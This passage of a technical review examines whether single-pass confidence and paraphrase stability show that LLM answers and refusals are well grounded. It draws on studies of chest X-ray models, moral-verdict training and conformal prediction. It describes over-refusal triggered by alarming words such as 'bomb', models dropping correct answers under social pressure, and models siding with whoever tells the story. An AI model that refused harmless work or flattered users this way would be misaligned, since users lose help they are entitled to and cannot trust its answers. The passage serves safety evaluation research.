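where *δ* is the accepted chance that the true rate is higher. With *δ* at 5%, showing that fewer than 5% of passing prompts flip takes 59 prompts without a single flip, or 93 with one flip. At five paraphrases each, 59 prompts need about 300 rewordings. Showing that fewer than 1% flip takes 299 prompts without a flip. These numbers apply to a cut-off chosen in advance. Trying many cut-offs on the same prompts and keeping the most lenient makes the bound too optimistic unless the calculation allows for it.

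The guarantee also assumes that future prompts come from the same mix as the sample. When Salem and colleagues changed the proportions of different groups of questions, a single cut-off exceeded the allowed error rate in up to 47% of trials. Separate cut-offs for groups defined by subject and difficulty eliminated these failures on one set of science questions for two of the three models, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. The third model, Gemma 3 4B, had less reliable confidence scores and had to withhold even more answers. Refusals could have the same problem. In Larsen's data, requests for copyrighted material were far less stable than other harmful requests, so a cut-off certified on a sample with few of them could fail once users sent more.

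## Is a confident and stable answer a well-grounded one?

A confident and stable answer is not necessarily well grounded. A model can give the same answer with high probability across paraphrases and still base it on an irrelevant feature of the prompt. Suppose a model wrongly refuses to explain how to calibrate a bomb calorimeter, a standard instrument for measuring the heat of combustion, because the prompt contains the word "bomb". Most paraphrases will keep the instrument's name, so the model will refuse those too, perhaps with a probability of 0.99 each time.

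Confidence and grounding can combine in four ways:

| | Well-grounded | Not well-grounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | A model refuses to help poison a neighbor's dog, but would explain how to protect the dog from poison. | A model refuses the calorimeter question because of the word "bomb". |
| **Unsure** | A model is torn over a question about painkiller overdoses, which a nurse or a person in danger might ask, and its margin moves when the prompt makes one of these more likely. | A model wavers over a harmless question about kitchen knives because an alarming word pulls one way and a cheerful tone the other. |

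A confidence screen passes answers in the top row and flags those in the bottom row, so it would pass the calorimeter refusal and flag the painkiller question, where doubt is reasonable.

### How to test for grounding

A grounding test changes or removes the information an answer should depend on, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the answer changes. A paraphrase test changes only the wording. A model that says yes to everything passes every paraphrase test because its answer never changes, and it fails every grounding test for the same reason.

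Let *m*(*w*, *e*) be the decision margin for wording *w* and evidence *e*. Single-pass confidence depends on the size of this margin for one wording and one set of evidence, while grounding depends on how the margin changes when *e* changes. If a model says yes to "Is there fluid around the lungs?" with a margin of 5, we can't tell from that margin alone whether it would be −5 or still 5 for an X-ray without fluid.

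A good test also needs a control, which is an edit of similar size that has no bearing on the answer. Without it, a model that changes its answer after any edit would look grounded.

### Stable answers without the image

Medical image models suit this test because the question and the evidence are separate inputs. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, a larger benchmark than their entropy study, collected 26,850 chest X-ray questions with about 93,000 paraphrases. For three models, they also replaced the X-ray with a blank gray image or with another patient's X-ray:

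| Model | Questions that flip under paraphrase | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

The most stable model's answers also depended least on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that a low flip rate may come from ignoring the X-ray. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and CheXagent doesn't fit this pattern because it flipped most often but used the image less than MedGemma 4B did.

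MedGemma 27B could also have produced these figures while using the images. Suppose a model uses every X-ray, answers yes to 11% of them, and answers no to a blank image. Replacing the X-ray with a blank image would leave its answer unchanged 89% of the time, and replacing it with another patient's X-ray would change the answer about 20% of the time. These two measures alone can't distinguish a model that ignores images from one that uses them but seldom answers yes.

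A model can become more stable and rely more on the image at the same time. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a component of MedGemma 4B's hidden state that responds to formal wording, and set it to zero. The flip rate fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and the share of answers that stayed the same with a blank image fell from 66.4% to 63.1%. Accuracy dropped by 1.3 percentage points. In a separate check of 200 X-rays, attention to the region a radiologist had marked was 41% lower when the answer flipped. Attention is an imperfect sign of what a model uses, but this suggests that a model's unstable answers may be less grounded than its stable ones, even if the most stable model overall is poorly grounded.

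### Confidence when the evidence matters

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer et al., 2026) reports a better-controlled test. Each X-ray was replaced with one from another patient with the same diagnosis for the finding in question, and then with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. A grounded answer should stay the same after the first swap and change after the second.

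LLaVA-Med 7B said yes to every question, so neither swap changed any of its answers. Mistral Small 4 changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the diagnosis changed and 13.6% when it didn't, so its answers hardly followed the diagnosis. Three other multimodal models did use the image, though only in part:

| Share of correct answers that changed | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3-VL 32B | MedGemma 1.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
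| X-ray with the opposite diagnosis | 53.6% | 48.4% | 53.5% |
| X-ray with the same diagnosis | 22.3% | 25.7% | 23.9% |
| Marked region covered | 29.8% | 17.5% | 33.5% |
| Comparable region covered | 9.6% | 13.5% | 15.3% |

Accuracy did not show which models used the image. On questions where the finding was always present, a text-only version of MedGemma scored 91.8% without any image, 4.5 points higher than Gemma 4.

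The last two rows of the table come from a second test on the same set. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. They called a correct answer grounded if it then changed, and compared the model's original confidence in the two groups. Confidence here is the probability of the chosen answer on the unaltered X-ray:

| Average confidence | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3-VL 32B | MedGemma 1.5 4B |
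|---|---|---|---|
| Answer depended on the marked region | 97.9% | 82.3% | 95.0% |
| Answer did not depend on it | 99.7% | 93.5% | 99.7% |

In all three models, correct answers that depended on the marked region had lower confidence than correct answers that did not. A confidence cut-off would therefore tend to withhold a larger share of the answers that depended on the region. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance.

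The way the groups were formed could produce this pattern by itself, so the result doesn't show that using the evidence makes a model less confident. Suppose covering the region lowers every margin by 2 logits. Answers with an original margin below 2 logits (a confidence below 0.88) will change, and the rest will not. The changed answers will have lower original confidence, even though the model used the region equally in every case.

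An answer that stays the same when the marked region is covered may still be well-grounded in another part of the image. When two radiologists read 100 of these X-rays with the marked region covered, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other only 13.3%. It is safer to conclude that high confidence is no evidence that an answer depends on the marked region.

Confidence in the same answer can vary with the image as well as the prompt. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that deliberately altered images can make a model more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones without changing a word of any answer.

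### Are answers without evidence easier to shake?

Stability would still be a useful sign of grounding if models changed ungrounded answers more readily when challenged. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 questions from the Italian licensing exam for doctors. A model answered each question once with its medical image and once with a white placeholder. The researchers then either asked the model to reconsider or told it that three specialists agreed on a different answer.

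| First challenge | Answers that changed, real image | Answers that changed, blank image |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Three specialists disagree | 94.4% | 98.1% |

Simple doubt changed answers given without the image no more often than answers given with it, and possibly less often. The claim about specialists changed nearly every answer, which left little room for a difference between the two conditions. The model mentioned that the image was missing on 35 of the 60 questions, but still gave a confident answer on 29 of them.

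The study is a weaker test of grounding than it first appears. For 38 of the 60 questions, the model had reliably reached the right answer from the text alone, so its answers had some basis even with a blank image. Only four questions clearly needed the image. The study also measured stability under social pressure, not under rewording, and a model might give in to a doubtful user and still answer every paraphrase the same way. It did not measure token probabilities.

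### What carries over to refusals

The reasoning behind these tests also applies to refusals. A refusal should depend on what the answer would let someone do, so it should change when the harm changes but not when only the wording does. The percentages don't apply to refusals, because they depend on how often these models say yes and how much of the answer they can guess from the question.

The test is also harder to run on refusals. Researchers can swap an X-ray without changing the question, but they can't change whether a text prompt is harmful without changing its wording. They can also take the right answer for an X-ray from a radiology report, whereas people have to agree on which requests are harmful.

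Zhang and colleagues found that synonym swaps made refusals of harmless prompts less frequent, and that adding a single word with no role in the request could also change the refusal rate. For 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5 4B almost never refused, appending the words that moved its hidden state furthest toward refusal raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. On harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, words such as "whimsical" and "poetic" lowered the rate by 30 points. These rates come from repeated sampling, so they don't show how confident the model was in a single pass.

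In 98.6% of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have misunderstood the request rather than merely reacted to the word. Either way, the refusal depends on a word unrelated to what the user wanted. The slightly greater stability that Larsen found for prompts with alarming words is therefore not a sign that the answers are better grounded.

### Wrong answers that survive rewording

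Text-only questions show how many errors a paraphrase test can miss. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in many wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. They sorted each model's errors on the original wording into three groups. An error is a "semantic illusion" if some other version of the prompt gets the right answer, and a "confabulation" if every version gets a wrong answer and the model never expresses doubt. The third group contains errors where the model never gave the right answer but sometimes expressed doubt.

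| | Some version gets it right | Always wrong, never in doubt | Never right, sometimes in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions ask only for an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One instruction allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

With ordinary instructions, more than a third of the errors persisted across every rewording with no expression of doubt. Some of these errors might still count as flips, because a model can give a different wrong answer to each version. The share also depends on how many versions the researchers try, since a single right answer removes a question from the group.

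When the model was allowed to say "I don't know", it expressed doubt instead of making most of the persistent errors. Seven uncertainty-based detection methods missed an average of 50.4% of the errors that remained, compared with 35.9% of the errors that some rewording corrected, although the methods varied widely. Methods that used a model's internal state detected persistent errors better than those that relied on its written expressions of doubt.

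"Confident" in this study means only that the model expressed no doubt. The model's token probabilities may still have been low on some persistent errors, and a single-pass screen would then catch those errors. But a screen trained to predict flips isn't trained to flag an error that stays the same in every wording.

### Steadier moral verdicts that are no better

A similar problem arises when training rewards consistency or decisiveness. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model compared its own arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred. The researchers then tested it on other moral questions:

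| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Verdicts became about twice as steady under reordering, but the model was almost as likely as before to side with the narrator. The second row tests grounding. If two friends fall out and each describes the quarrel, a model should not tell both that they did nothing wrong. Yet it could give that answer consistently across every paraphrase of either story, just as the X-ray model always outputs yes.

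De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model and did not measure its confidence, so the study can't show whether its token probabilities rose along with its consistency. Two variants of the training gave similar results, so the pattern is less likely to be a fluke. Putting four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, lowered order flips to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%. It also raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%, so consistency and one kind of grounding can improve while another kind gets much worse.

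### Training confidence to follow the evidence

Training can make a model's confidence follow the evidence. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) introduces SuffiCE, which estimates from a single pass whether a model has enough information to answer correctly. The prompt offers two options, A for answering now and S for seeking more information. Confidence is the softmax probability of A over the two.

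Li and colleagues train this score by showing the model the same question with different pieces of evidence. For each version, they sample ten answers and use the share that are correct as the score's target.

Varying the evidence matters because a score can be calibrated without changing when the evidence does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time without a key paragraph and 90% of the time with it. A score of 0.5 in both cases is right on average but doesn't show whether the paragraph is missing, much like the simulated estimator described earlier that ignored the answer. Li and colleagues prove that the squared error of a score is the sum of the error in each question's average and the error in how the score changes between versions of the same question. In this example, all of the error comes from how the score changes between versions.

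One of their cases concerns a newborn with a blocked bowel. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, which only a biopsy can confirm:

| Evidence shown | Share of correct answers | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and physical exam | 40% | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

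Before training, the model was almost certain whatever information it was given. After training, it became confident only once the biopsy was included. Training had a similar effect on questions that required linking facts from three paragraphs. With only the first two, the model answered correctly 6% of the time, and training lowered its confidence from 0.71 to 0.16.

Across four models and three datasets, training reduced the average squared error of the confidence score by 20% to 60%. Li and colleagues also measured the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in the success rate as they added evidence. On the three-paragraph questions, training raised this correlation from 0.27–0.43 to 0.61–0.72. On the two medical datasets it reached only 0.39–0.63, so confidence still often did not change with the evidence.

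SuffiCE makes the model's confidence depend on the evidence, but not its answer. Suppose researchers used SuffiCE to train the model that says yes to every X-ray question. If the model could read the images at all, it might learn to be confident when the finding was present and unsure when it was absent. It would still say yes to everything, but its wrong answers would be easy to catch. Adapting SuffiCE to refusals would require requests that vary in harmfulness and agreement about which ones the model should refuse.

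### Pairs of prompts that differ in harm

Even a perfect predictor of flips would miss any failure that no rewording reveals. It would pass the calorimeter refusal, the reassurance given to both sides of a quarrel, and an unsafe answer that a model gives in every wording. Pairs of prompts that differ in actual harm can expose these failures. Consider the margin toward refusing for two imaginary models, where a positive margin means that the model refuses:

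| Prompt | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get into my own car without a key? | −4 | −4 |
| How do I break into my own car without a key? | −3 | 3 |
| How do I get into my neighbor's car without a key? | 3 | −3 |
| How do I break into my neighbor's car without a key? | 4 | 4 |

The two models are equally confident on every prompt, at 0.95 or 0.98, so a confidence screen would treat them identically. But X responds mainly to the harm. Its margin rises by 7 when "my own" becomes "my neighbor's" and by only 1 when "get into" becomes "break into". Y responds mainly to the alarming phrase, and the same changes raise its margin by 1 and 7, respectively.

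Real models may be closer to X. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming words separately. In one test, it found refusal rates of 66% for harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% for harmful prompts without them, and 12% for harmless prompts with them.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues built pairs of this kind for vision-language models in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026). In one pair, the same photo of a railing at a cliff edge appears with the questions "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" In other pairs, the question stays the same and a small part of the image changes, such as the color of a traffic light. The model judges whether each combination of image and question is safe, and the researchers measure the margin between "Yes" and "No" from a single pass.

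Three models judged both versions correctly in 28 to 43 of the 57 pairs that differed by a word, but in only 15 to 28 of the 60 that differed in the image. To check whether the models had failed to detect the hazard, the researchers also asked about it directly, for example whether the light was red. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model called an unsafe image safe, it answered this question correctly, so it had detected the hazard. Strengthening the model's attention to the relevant parts of the image corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards, which suggests that the information was present but had too little influence on the verdict.

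*SafetyPairs* (2025) contains more than 1,500 pairs of images that differ only in what makes one of them unsafe, and vision-language models struggle to tell them apart.

A test for refusals could pair each request with two variants, one that differs in harm and one that differs only in wording. A well-grounded decision would change for the first but not for the second. The test would have to measure the margin between refusing and complying, not the model's assessment of the request, because *OpenSafeIntent* showed that assessments and answers can differ.

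## When is one pass enough, and when are several needed?

One pass is enough to choose which prompts to check first if the model's opening tokens settle its decision and the user can see those tokens' probabilities. Measuring how often the model changes its decision takes several runs, preferably over several wordings.

### What each method can detect

Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and consider four imaginary prompts:

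| How the model behaves | Confidence from one pass | Ten runs of one wording | One run on each of ten wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 60 to 40 on every wording | 0.60 | about 6 to 4 | about 6 to 4 |
| Firmly refuses half of the wordings and firmly answers the rest | 0.95 | 9 or 10 agree | about 5 to 5 |
| Opens every response the same way, then decides 60 to 40 | 0.99 | about 6 to 4 | about 6 to 4 |
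| Refuses every wording for a bad reason | 0.99 | all agree | all agree |

A single pass detects only a model that is split between complying and refusing on every wording. Repeated runs of the same prompt also detect a model that decides late in its response. Only testing new wordings reveals that a firm decision depends on how the user phrased the request. None of these three methods detects a model that consistently refuses for a bad reason, so checking for that requires a grounding test.

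Running a model once on each wording of a request can give mixed decisions either because its decision varies from run to run on every wording, or because its decision is consistent on each wording but differs between wordings. Telling these cases apart takes several runs per wording, or the token probabilities from one pass on each.

### Repeated runs of one wording

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement between runs of the same prompt reveals wrong answers. They ran 130 prompts five times each on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, at a temperature of 0.7. The prompts were school math problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a checkable rule, such as writing a sentence without digits. They counted the most common answer as the model's answer.

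When all five runs agreed, the answer was wrong in 40 of 421 cases (9.5%). When any run differed, the answer was wrong in 61 of 99 cases (61.6%). The cases with disagreement made up 19% of the total and contained 60% of the errors. The other 40% of the errors were the same in every run, so comparing runs could not detect them.

Arana and colleagues' five-run method had an AUROC for errors ranging from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not compare it with token probabilities, so the study doesn't show that five runs are better than one pass. They also measured errors, not flips under rewording.

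The number of runs needed depends on the temperature. Larsen took Llama 3.1 8B's most common decision over five seeds as the reference, then checked how often fewer runs would have given the same one:

| Temperature | One run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

For agreement above 97%, Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at 0.3, and five at 0.7 or 1.0. An evaluation that mixes temperatures needs ten runs. The advice to use five is the least certain, because agreement is measured against a reference made from those same five runs, so a match is guaranteed.

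These run counts are enough to show a model's usual decision, but too small for finding rare unsafe answers. If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, five runs will usually miss it, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes 59 runs, though some requests need far fewer. Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one compliant answer in 20 runs, and for half of them the expected number of attempts to get one was two or less.

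### Runs over several wordings

A fixed number of runs usually provides more information if each uses a different wording. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this with 1,000 questions from each of two factual datasets. They converted each answer into a vector and used the total variance of the vectors as a measure of uncertainty. The table shows how well this measure separated GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones. (Cox and colleagues call this calibration, but AUROC measures ranking.)

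| Runs | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Six runs of one wording | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| One run on each of six wordings | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| Twelve runs of one wording | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| Two runs on each of six wordings | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Running six wordings once each did slightly better than running one wording twelve times, and it takes half the compute if the paraphrases already exist. Paraphrasing didn't reduce accuracy, but raising the temperature to get more varied answers did.

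The benefit of using several wordings depended on the model's training. With twelve runs, using six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836 for Llama 2 Chat, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base model without chat training. Chat training can concentrate probability on a single answer, so rerunning the same wording would reveal less. These models are now old, and the study measured errors, not flips between wordings.

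Cox and colleagues also separate uncertainty due to wording from other uncertainty. They split the total variance into the average variance within a wording and the variance between the wordings' average answers, much as the earlier two-wording example split entropy. Their prompt-sensitivity ratio is the between-wording variance divided by the total. Even for a model that ignores wording, the ratio stays above zero because averages over a few runs differ by chance. Cox and colleagues put this baseline at one divided by the number of runs per wording, or 16.7% for six runs. On TriviaQA, with two wordings and six runs of each, the ratio was 38.0% for Llama 2 Chat and 34.0% for the base model. They conclude that chat training made the model more sensitive to wording.

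This comparison may be misleading because of how the ratio is calculated for questions with no variance. The formula avoids dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator, which sets the ratio to 50% when every answer is identical. If the published figures are averages over questions, a model that gives the same answer every time would score 50%, well above the baseline. Llama 2 Chat could therefore have the higher ratio partly because it repeats itself more often.

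### Conformal prediction with paraphrases

Conformal prediction offers a statistical guarantee that the other methods lack. It outputs a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. With 99 calibration questions whose answers are known, it works as follows:

1. Score the right answer to each question by how unlikely the model found it, for example 1 minus its probability.
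2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new question, include every answer that scores at or below the cut-off.

If the new question comes from the same source as the others, a condition called exchangeability, its right answer is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the cut-off 90% of the time. This guarantee is an average over questions, so the rate can be lower for a particular kind of question.

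The set can still change when the question is reworded. To address this, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, average the scores of six paraphrases of each question. The scores come from a small classifier that takes the model's hidden state as input and is trained on questions with known answers.

The usual guarantee applies if the calibration questions and the new questions are all in their original wording, or all reworded by the same process. If only the new questions are reworded, Xin and colleagues also need to assume "distributional closedness", which means that paraphrasing a paraphrase produces the same wordings, with the same probabilities, as paraphrasing the original. For example, "Which river runs through Vienna?" and "Vienna's river, what's it called?" would have to lead to the same range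 of rewordings.

Real paraphrasing models probably violate this assumption, because they tend to reword casual questions casually. Xin and colleagues prove that the success rate then changes by at most the number of paraphrases times the average distance between the two distributions of rewordings. With six paraphrases and a distance of 0.02, a guaranteed success rate of 90% could fall to 78%. When they reworded only the new questions in tests on five datasets, the actual rate ranged from 85.5% to 93.1%.

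Most of the improvement came from the classifier, which needs only one pass on one wording. It reduced the average set from 2.89 answers to 1.37, out of six options. With a classifier also trained on paraphrases, averaging over six paraphrases reduced the average set only from 1.36 to 1.33. Averaging did make the sets steadier, reducing the average number of answers that entered or left a set after rewording from 0.20 to 0.17. Without the classifier, averaging the model's raw probabilities over six paraphrases made the sets less steady, raising this number from 0.36 to 0.58.

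The full method took 23 to 83 times as long as a single pass, mostly because a model had to write the paraphrases. In principle, it could be adapted to refusals by treating the decision a model makes on most wordings as the right answer. A set containing both "refuse" and "comply" would then mark a prompt as uncertain. The guarantee would not cover jailbreaks, because attackers choose wordings unlike those used for calibration.

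### A two-stage screen

A two-stage screen uses one pass on every prompt to decide which ones to reword. The first stage has to use few tokens, as another experiment by Arana and colleagues illustrates. They had the models redo only the 99 unstable cases with step-by-step reasoning, which used a total of about 738,000 tokens, compared with a total of 952,000 for redoing all 520. The difference implies that redoing a case took about 500 tokens, so the five runs that identified the unstable cases would account for more than 90% of the 738,000.

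Sadanandan and Behzadan's X-ray results can stand in for a single-pass screen that flags the least confident 20% of prompts. Applied to 10,000 prompts, their flip rates give:

| | Prompts | Flip-prone prompts | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 754 | 37.7% |
| Passed | 8,000 | 456 | 5.7% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,210 | 12.1% |

Testing five rewordings of each flagged prompt takes 10,000 extra runs, compared with 50,000 for testing every prompt. Testing only the flagged prompts catches about 62% of all flip-prone prompts, or one for about every 13 extra runs. Finding the other 456 would take the remaining 40,000 runs, or about 88 each.

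The same 10,000 runs could instead test one rewording of every prompt. That would catch more flip-prone prompts than the two-stage screen's 754 only if, on average, more than about three of five rewordings of such a prompt changed the model's answer.

Missing 38% of flip-prone prompts is acceptable when the aim is to sort prompts for review. A team with time to examine 2,000 prompts would find about 754 flip-prone ones by starting with those where the model was least confident, but only about 242 by choosing at random. The screen does no harm as long as nobody treats the prompts it doesn't flag as cleared.

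Missing 38% of flip-prone prompts is not acceptable when certifying that a model is safe. About one in every 18 passed prompts would still be flip-prone, and an attacker needs only one that works. The team could at least estimate how many it missed by rewording a random sample of the passed prompts. Testing 200 would take 1,000 runs and measure a flip rate of 5.7% to within about three percentage points.

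The miss rate for refusals could be much higher, because the X-ray model had been trained to answer consistently. Before that training, it flipped on most questions, so flagging 20% of all questions would have missed at least 73% of the ones it flipped on.

### Which models provide token probabilities?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its logits, but commercial services may restrict access to them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models says the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject it. If the same log-probability rule applies to them, neither provides the scores that a single-pass screen needs.

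When OpenAI's models provide token probabilities, these come from the model with reasoning turned off and may be a poor guide to its decisions with reasoning turned on.

Access to log-probabilities can also depend on details of the request. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported getting log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-5.4, but the same request failed on GPT-5.4 mini. In another, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted confidence scores for labels got an empty list whenever the output had to follow a fixed format.

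A user who can't see token probabilities can roughly estimate them by running a prompt many times. At temperature 1, 100 runs are enough to estimate a probability of 0.95 to within about four percentage points. Showing that a probability is above 0.99 takes about 300 runs that all produce the same decision. Stated confidence takes far fewer runs to obtain, but it is only loosely related to token probabilities.

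When only a few runs are possible, it is usually better to use them on several wordings. A user could run each prompt once as written and once as a paraphrase, then test more rewordings where the two decisions differ. Some of those differences will be noise, especially since *Using GPT-6* also tells developers to remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on, so they can't set it to 0. Rerunning the original wording a few times would help estimate how often the decision changes by chance.
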